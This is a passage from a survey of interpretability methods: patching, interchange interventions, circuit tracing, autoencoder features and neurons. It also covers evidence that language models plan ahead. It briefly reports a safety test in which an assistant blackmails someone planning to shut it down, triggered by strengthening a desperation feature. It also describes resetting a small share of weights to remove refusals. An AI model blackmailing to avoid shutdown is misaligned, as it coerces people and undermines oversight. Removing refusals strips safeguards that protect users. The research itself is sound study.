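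Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, (w = x) = (y = z). For an algorithm that works out both equalities first, the method reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search through groups of neurons. Another algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step, also solves the task but scored only 0.49 to 0.55, about chance. The test can therefore reject an algorithm that produces all the right answers. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the data used to fit the rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the same kind of swap to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

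### Activations outside the normal range

Replacing part of an activation can create a combination that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

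In tests, three common methods of altering activations produced values that differed from natural activations more than natural activations differed from each other. The methods were patching along an average difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search.

Grant and colleagues call some departures harmless, and they don't conclude that the methods are invalid. For example, if the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v doesn't change the layer's output. They call departures "pernicious" when these activate hidden pathways or change behaviour in ways the experiment does not measure. The same departure can be harmless for one claim and misleading for another. In this example, adding v can still change how much each weight contributes to the output, even though the output stays the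 same.

Their proposed remedy trains the alignment to keep altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departures without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the remedy shrinks departures in general rather than targeting the pernicious ones. The paper adds pathways to a real model that have no effect on the test prompts, so that researchers know which interventions give misleading results and can check whether a detector catches them.

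### Components that take over

A component can be solely responsible for the answer in a normal run and still seem unimportant when researchers remove it. If two parallel components can each produce the answer alone, both seem unimportant when researchers remove them one at a time.

In a related effect, called self-repair, a second component becomes active only when the first is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case from indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Attention heads called "name movers" normally help to produce the name, but when researchers ablate one of them, a backup head does so instead.

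The compensation seems incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda report that backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution in McGrath and colleagues' *The Hydra Effect* (2023). At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. The head would still be detectable, but a researcher who took 0.6 as its normal contribution would underestimate it by a factor of more than three.

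Restoring tests can find parallel parts that breaking tests miss. Removing parts in combination can also find them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so a proposed circuit that omits them may appear to recover the model's full performance even if it includes only half of the helpful heads. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

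### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction is more precise than patching a whole component, but it can produce an effect the component doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a direction combines two unrelated properties. One part of the direction differs between the two prompts but has no connection to the output. The other part, called dormant, could change the output but is equally active on both prompts.

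Take an activation with two numbers, where only the second affects the output. Let it be (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Copying the whole activation from A into B gives (1, 0) and leaves the output as it was, because the second number is still 0. Now copy only the value along v = (1, 1)/√2. The values along v are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the patch adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1):

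(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

After the patch, the second number is 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes. If it happens to change in the expected direction, researchers appear to have found a variable that the model uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in the task with John and Mary. Using distributed alignment search, they identified a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer played a negligible role. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

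Patching the example along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), which has the opposite effect on the output. One could therefore also say that the component contains two real influences that normally cancel, and that the patch separated them. Makelov and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely in general, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction. In a 2024 reply, according to two later papers, Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice and argued that such effects can still be meaningful.

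Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case when the question is why the model gave a particular answer. Even if the two influences are real, together they contribute nothing to the difference between the prompts, so the patch shows a way to change the answer but not what made the answers differ.

The natural check is to patch the whole component as well and see whether the effect disappears. This isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. They had supported that direction with further experiments on how the model uses it. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help much either, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the difference between the two activations. In the example, the edit has length 1.41 and the difference has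 length 2.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers also use patching to decide where to edit a model's knowledge. Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching to locate the components involved in recalling a fact, and then changed the weights there. Their edit adds one simple term to a weight matrix W:

W′h = Wh + (k · h)u

The vector k represents the subject of the fact. When an activation h lines up with k, the layer adds a vector u that pushes the answer toward the new fact.

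Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) observed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that such edits can succeed even in weights that supposedly don't contain the fact. If patching had found where the model stores the fact, one would expect edits to work best there. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This is plausible because the added term in the formula doesn't depend on the old fact being stored in W.

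An edit's success is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found where the fact is stored, though it doesn't show that the original location was wrong. Patching tests which activations carry the information when the model answers normally, whereas a successful edit shows only that a change at that location is enough to alter the answer. Makelov and colleagues also cite findings that editing a fact often leaves the model's answers about related facts unchanged, even when those facts follow from the edited one. We would expect this if the edit only added a new response to the subject's name.

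### Several algorithms with the same score

Interchange interventions can also support explanations that contradict each other. Consider a network whose hidden layer holds the three inputs a, b and c, and whose output adds them all in one step. The hypothesis that the network first computes a + b corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Replacing the value along that direction for the input (1, 3, 5) with the value for (4, 5, 6) gives (3.5, 5.5, 5), which sums to 14, matching the predicted 9 + 5. The rival hypothesis that the network first computes b + c corresponds to (0, 1, 1)/√2. The same replacement along this direction gives (1, 4.5, 6.5), which sums to 12, matching the predicted 1 + 11.

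Both hypotheses score 100% on all possible swaps, although the network computes neither partial sum. The test shows that the output depends on a and b only through their total, which is true of any network that adds correctly, but it doesn't show that the network computed this total before adding c. Grant and colleagues cite researchers, including Méloux and colleagues, who found that circuits can be redundant or can combine in more ways than current methods can list.

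Geiger and colleagues found a related ambiguity in BERT. They trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, and proposed that it represents whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". The best alignment in layer 9 scored 1.00, but an algorithm that stored only the first word's identity scored 0.96 in the same layer. The supposed entailment representation could also be split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of 0.98. They concluded that BERT was storing the identities of both words. The same check on their equality network scored only 0.51, so that network's representation of whether two objects match could not be reduced to the objects' identities.

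### Alignments that do the computing

If the method of matching variables to activations is flexible enough, it can perform the algorithm that it is meant to find in the network. For example, a network might have memorised the answer to every equality problem without ever comparing objects. A complicated nonlinear map could read the input from the activations, compute whether w = x, and store the result as a variable. After a swap, the reverse map could return the activation for some other input with the required equalities, and the network would look up the right answer. The network would pass the test even though only the map had compared the objects.

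*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* summarises Sutter and colleagues' general result that sufficiently expressive maps can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues add that the result relies on several assumptions, including that the map can be nonlinear. Under those assumptions, even a network with random weights could be aligned with any algorithm.

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, which rules out maps as powerful as the one imagined here. Even so, Geiger and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they applied the search to untrained networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. The search could not raise the accuracy of the swaps in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was much more random structure to search. This resembles a large probe's ability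 to learn random labels, and the same precaution applies, which is to run the search on an untrained network of the same size. Requiring a linear map is also reasonable, but it assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, so a low score may mean only that this assumption is wrong.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi and colleagues built a framework on Pearl's three levels that addresses many of these problems. A researcher using it identifies exactly what a study claims and which other explanations its evidence leaves open. The table paraphrases some of their cases.

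| Claim | What the usual experiment shows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses this property | A probe can predict it | An edit to the property that changes the output |
| This component is necessary | Patching it is enough to shift the output | Evidence that the output would have differed without it, with a statement of what stays fixed |
| This is the circuit for a behaviour | One set of components whose alteration changes the behaviour | Evidence against other circuits of a stated kind |
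| The model represents honesty along this direction | Steering along it changes behaviour | The same effect on other data, without effects on unrelated concepts |
| This mechanism is general | An effect on the tested prompts | Tests on a wider, stated range of prompts |

By these standards, the restored share of 0.75 in the Colosseum example supports only the claim that, for this pair of prompts, inserting this activation is enough to make "Rome" more likely than "Paris". Joshi and colleagues recommend also testing whether breaking the same activation in the clean run changes the answer, which would be a practical step toward showing that the activation is necessary. But self-repair can hide a component's importance in that test, so even if the answer didn't change, the model might still have relied on the activation in the original run.

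The framework's pilot study shows how hard it is to classify claims in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original ratings, with human oversight. Seven language models then rated the same 186 claims under a fixed procedure and judged 34% to 66% of them, depending on the model, to be worded more strongly than the evidence allowed. The framework also classifies interchange interventions inconsistently. Its checklist counts them as counterfactual evidence, but its detailed discussion treats them as ordinary interventions. The second classification fits better, because the accuracy score averages over many pairs of inputs, whereas a counterfactual claim concerns a single case.

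## Can the steps between prompt and output be traced?

Circuit tracing is meant to diagram the intermediate steps without starting from a hypothesis, whereas patching tests activations a researcher has already chosen and interchange interventions test an algorithm someone has already proposed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known method. Researchers train a network to express the model's computation in features that people can label, then build a feature attribution graph by estimating how the active features influenced one another and a chosen output token.

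### Learning the features

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as a sum of a few learned directions:

ĥ = c + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Each direction d(i) has length 1, c is a constant vector, and f(i) is the strength of feature i. An encoder computes the strengths as f(i) = max(0, e(i) · h + b(i)), so a feature stays at zero unless h points far enough along e(i). In the basic version, training adjusts all these numbers over a large collection of activations to minimise

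loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f(1) + f(2) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero for any given text.

Suppose h is (3, 4), c is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together reproduce h exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third reproduces it alone with a strength of 5, so its penalty is lower. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for two properties that often occur together in this proportion, training favours a single feature for the pair, whether or not the model processes the pair as a unit.

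The penalty also makes reconstructions slightly inaccurate because it shrinks feature strengths. With λ = 0.4, the best strength for the third feature is 4.8 rather than 5, because the lower value adds 0.04 of error but reduces the penalty by 0.08. Later designs use other penalties and thresholds to reduce this shrinkage.

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of computation. It receives the same input x as an MLP, and its training target is the MLP's output:

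MLP(x) ≈ b + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a model strengthens the same information over five layers, an ordinary transcoder may need five nearly identical features in a row, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. The resulting diagrams are shorter but may skip steps the model takes.

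### From replacement model to graph

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy because small errors in early layers affect everything after them. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

For any particular prompt they therefore build a corrected version. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and normalisation factors, and hold both fixed. At every layer and position they also add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation of it. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the added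 differences would make the outputs match even if the features were useless.

Because attention and normalisation are fixed, the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear. The graph's edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = f(s) × w(s → t)

where w is the effect of one unit of s on t's input, added up over all direct paths between them. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, computes these direct effects for every active feature, input token and error node (a node for one of the added differences). The target can be another feature or an output logit.

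In a hypothetical example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives an input of 2.5 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a feature for naming capitals, and 0.5 from a minor feature. Their shares of its input are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The "Austin" feature supplies 0.8 of the input to the "Austin" logit, and the "Texas" feature supplies the other 0.2 directly. The total influence of the "Texas" feature on the logit is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The capital feature's influence is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the minor feature's is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

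In a full graph, the same calculation adds up all routes, using the formula that Walker and Ewetz later applied to sentences. Unlike them, Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values, so a feature that suppresses others still counts as influential. To prune the graph, software ranks the nodes by total influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the influence. In the example, this removes only the minor feature. A similar rule with a threshold of 98% removes weak edges. According to Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically makes a graph about ten times smaller.

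Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The edges are calculated, but a label such as "Texas" is an interpretation that needs separate testing.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one of its 2025 studies, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state first and then that state's capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the two names often appear together.

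In the graph, features for Dallas activated a group related to Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. These two groups then activated features that promote "Austin". A weaker path also ran from the Dallas features toward "Austin" without passing through the Texas group.

The researchers tested the graph on the original model, which uses its own MLPs instead of transcoders and whose attention can respond to changes. When they suppressed one group of features, the groups that the graph placed after it generally weakened, as expected. They also ran a matching prompt about Oakland, which activated features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

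Similar swaps with Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced the corresponding capitals. Some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger intervention, which the researchers took as a sign that those features fit less naturally into the computation. A stronger intervention is also more likely to create activations unlike any the model normally produces.

The swap with California is good evidence that the model used information about the state. General disruption of the model's computation might have made "Austin" less likely, but it is unlikely to have produced "Sacramento" while the prompt still said "Dallas". Input attribution could not have identified this step because "Texas" does not appear in the prompt. But the direct path was also present, so the swap does not measure how much of the original answer came from the two-step route.

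### How the model added 36 and 59

The second case concerns the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed two parallel paths, not the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. One path used features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate the sum at roughly 92. The other handled the final digit. It contained a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table: when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, it promotes answers ending in 5.

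It takes both paths to determine the answer. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, at 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. The estimate therefore only needs to be close enough to select the right ten.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. That method is a correct way to solve the sum, but it did not match the traced computation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations, and separately learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. The result does not imply that the model was concealing its method.

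The lookup features also appeared outside explicit sums, such as when the model had to infer a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature for endings of 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the output changed as predicted, which is causal evidence for the final-digit path. It is harder to establish that the model did not carry a 1, since a node may be missing only because the transcoder failed to capture it.

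The comparison also applies only when the model answers without writing out intermediate steps. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15", it might have used that text to produce its answer.

### What the graphs leave out

When much of the influence on an output runs through error nodes, which have no labels, the graph shows that something at a certain layer and position mattered but not what it was.

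Fixed attention patterns leave a different gap. The graph may show information moving from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but it cannot show why the model drew on that position rather than another. For tasks that depend mainly on finding the right place in the text, such as choosing the correct option in a multiple-choice question, this may be most of what one wants to know. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap. An attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is looking and one from the position it looks at. Writing both as sums of features splits the score into pairs:

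score = Σ f(i, looking) × f(j, looked at) × m(i, j)

The number m(i, j) comes from the attention head's weights. A large term means that two features together made the head attend to that position. Kamath and colleagues add this information to the graphs, which makes the graphs more complicated.

Each graph explains a single output token, or a few candidates for it, so a long answer would need hundreds of graphs and some way of combining them. A graph includes features at earlier positions, which is how Anthropic could study a planned rhyme, but a change of topic or a gradual shift in tone may not depend on any one token.

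Anthropic's researchers reported that, even for single tokens, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output, which is a fair description.

### Encoding a concept and choosing a word

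A graph built backward from a token can also miss information that the model represents but does not express in its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neutral report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform", after which the model may predict "removed". A graph for that token explains the harmless continuation but not how the model recognised the quotation as toxic.

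They therefore replaced the logit with the score of a linear probe, keeping the rest of the method the same. For each prompt they built one graph for the probe and one for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or those that appeared in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Tokens changed |
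|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the score by 60% without changing any predicted token. Removing those found only in the token's graph did the reverse. Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text are separable.

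The last row makes the separation less clear, because removing the shared features lowered both probe scores the most. It lowered the truthfulness score by 38.9 points, while removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered it by 12.0. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

Palit and colleagues also selected the features in a way that favours their conclusion. They count a feature as exclusive to the probe's graph only if it is absent from the graph for the next token, so if the graphs are accurate, removing it should leave that token unchanged. The test confirms this, which is useful, but they didn't remove random features for comparison. They also checked only the next token. Information about toxicity could have no effect on that token, "removed", and still affect a sentence the model writes later.

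### Learning which components matter

A graph's edges are estimates of causal effects, and the researchers run their interventions afterward. Another approach builds the interventions into the search. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a score for every component, such as an attention head or an MLP neuron. At each training step, the software draws a number k at random and keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components active. It replaces the others with their values from a contrasting prompt, and then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. To make this adjustment possible with gradients, the software blends the two values:

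new value = α × normal value + (1 − α) × value from the contrasting prompt

Here α is close to 1 for high-scoring components and close to 0 for low-scoring ones. Varying k produces a ranking in which each smaller set of components fits inside the larger ones, like the dolls in the method's name.

The method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains when only the selected components are active, averaged over sets of different sizes. A score of 1 would mean that the selected components reproduce the full model's preference, so an average of 5.6 means that they often favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when the selection leaves out components that count against that answer. The ranking is therefore good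 at finding components that support an answer, but an explanation of the model's output would also have to include those that oppose it. Arora and colleagues recognise that the measure can exceed 1 and add a second measure, based on whether the reduced model still prefers the right answer.

They also argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply, because their method learns a ranking instead of dividing up a fixed total, and directly optimises a task the researcher has defined, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. The drawback is that each ranking describes a whole set of prompts, whereas a feature attribution graph describes a single prompt.

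Arora and colleagues applied the same technique to weights, looking for the weight changes behind refusals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is a base model with further training. They trained the scores by reinforcement learning, using a judge's ratings of whether the model had refused. Resetting 1% of the weights to their values in the base model removed refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. This links a behaviour to its more distant cause in training, which neither prompts nor activations show directly. But as with edits to a model's facts, changing the behaviour doesn't prove that the other 99% of the weights play no part in it.

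### Features that look alike

Feature labels are a weak point of any graph. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it directly promotes. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), found that features can match in both respects and still affect the output differently. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, it activated two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

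The two features differed in which later features they connected to. The first connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", and the second to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the model's answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

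They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, varying the information it had about them. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information provided | Average rank score |
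|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was barely better than chance when it was based only on activating texts, the standard basis for labels. Information about downstream features helped more than information about promoted tokens, but the best score was still far from 0. There were only ten groups, all chosen to be hard, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary results from a lab meeting.

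The researchers also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant can blackmail someone who plans to shut it down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, and only that one made the model blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. This doesn't show that the feature would cause blackmail in an ordinary run.

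### Features or neurons?

All these methods except learned attribution depend on features from a second network, whose errors affect the explanation. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with roughly 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. Other researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that the usual summary scores were often not enough to tell whether the features reflected anything the model had learned.

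The second finding is a problem for anyone who wants a definitive list of a model's concepts. It matters less in the Texas case, because researchers justified the features' labels by swapping the features and observing what happened. A different transcoder might have divided the information about states differently and still allowed the same swap.

The obvious alternative is the MLP's own neurons, the hidden units that make up each MLP. A neuron adds its activation a(i) times a fixed vector v(i) to the residual stream, so apart from any constant term

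MLP(x) = a(1)v(1) + a(2)v(2) + …

This has the same form as a transcoder, but it is exact and needs no training. Researchers had moved away from neurons because many seemed to have no single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described a neuron in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

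Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe circuits as sparsely as autoencoder features do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. The researchers also repeated the task of naming the capital of the state a city is in, and found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps. Steering these neurons changed the answer, so the evidence for an internal "Texas" step doesn't depend on transcoders alone.

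A broader case for neurons followed in October and November 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's range) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also reinterpreted a famous neuron in an image model, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V-shapes.

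In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict the neurons' activations. A judge model given only a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the judge simulated strong activations token by token, and the simulations undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in each run of the model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

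A neuron's output can be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

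The progress since 2023 is real but easy to exaggerate. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started had judged only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, and thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90%. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even for the same model, the increase reflects both better tools and a different standard, and Cammarata says that such percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing.

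Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers that standard too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A general enough description can fit almost any set of examples after the fact. The predictions of Tigges and colleagues answer this objection better than the 90% estimate does, although telling text that strongly activates a neuron from random text is an easy test.

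Nanda also worries that understanding what single neurons do won't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may have important effects in combination. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and if it needed the same 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues left in place, about 24,000 would be involved in predicting each token. Even after labelling all of them, researchers would still have to explain the attention patterns and decide which few dozen neurons belong in an explanation of a particular word.

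## Do activations show where a text is heading?

A feature attribution graph explains a token by tracing backward from it. Researchers have also asked whether an activation contains information about words the model has not written yet. This is possible because attention lets the model use what it computed at the end of one line of a poem when it generates the last word of the next.

### Predicting later tokens

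An early test, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-J-6B, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers copied the activation at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether that run produced the same words. Their most successful version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens.

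At best, this version correctly predicted the token after next in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used counts of adjacent tokens. It worked best on activations from the middle layers, while the immediate next token was easiest to predict from the last layer.

Pal and colleagues probably made the test easier by using only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Supplying the tokens in between probably helped too, since "New" is already in the context when the model has to produce "York". Counts of adjacent tokens are also a weak comparison because they ignore the rest of the text.

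### Preparation or by-product

To write "New", GPT-J probably had to identify the place as New York. Information about "York" would then be present even if training had never rewarded the model for preparing it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this explanation "breadcrumbs", meaning that the features most useful for the present token also happen to help with later ones. The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something that doesn't help with the present token but may help with later ones.

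They separated the two by changing the training procedure. Training reduces the total loss, a measure of prediction error added up over all positions in a text:

total loss = ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(n)

The computation at position 5 affects the loss there and, through attention, at every later position. Ordinary training adjusts this computation to reduce all of those losses. In "myopic" training, the software blocks the signal from later losses, so training adjusts the computation at position 5 only to improve the prediction there. Later positions can still use the resulting activation, so a myopic model leaves breadcrumbs, but training never rewards it for pre-caching. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

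Wu and colleagues first showed on an artificial task that a small network can learn to pre-cache. At each position n, the network receives a number x(n) and a switch. If the switch is off, it has to repeat x(n). If the switch is on, it has to return

sin(10x(n−1)) + sin(10x(n−2)) + … + sin(10x(n−10))

The network doesn't need the sine of 10x(n) at position n, but computing it there reduces the computation required later. Probes showed that ordinary networks computed it at position n even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and each sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. In that setting, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.096, while the myopic network had a loss of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

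Pre-caching mattered much less on natural language. For a model with the smallest GPT-2's architecture, ordinary training gave a loss of 3.28 and myopic training gave 3.40, while a version that could not see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result may not hold for much larger models.

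These experiments explain why activations contain information about later tokens, but not what that information does. A breadcrumb can influence a later word as strongly as a pre-cached value can, and a pre-cached sine is a stored calculation that doesn't commit the network to a particular output.

### Predicting a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict properties of a whole response from the model's activations on the prompt. These properties included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the character chosen in a story and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. Dong and colleagues take the results as evidence that models plan their responses.

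But readers can predict a lot about an answer from its prompt. "Explain in one sentence" makes a short response likely, and a hard problem makes a long solution likely. A probe might detect only these properties of the prompt, so researchers need to compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, as Kazei did with probes for upcoming errors. That classifier should be strong, ideally another language model, because word counts would miss things like a problem's difficulty.

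Even a large advantage over such a baseline would not show that the response was already determined. Before the first token, the activations depend only on the prompt. If a model answers the same prompt twice, and random sampling produces 100 words the first time and 400 the second, both answers start from identical activations. A probe reading those activations could predict only which kind of response was more likely.

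Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to treating a probe's success at predicting future tokens as evidence of planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known causal evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

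The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features there represented "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. Rhyming features at the word "it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that fit the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In the original run, the "rabbit" features had promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which helped produce the comparison with a starving rabbit.

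The researchers also suppressed both candidate words and injected a "green" feature found in another poem. They tried this edit at each token in turn, and it affected the final word only when made at the newline.

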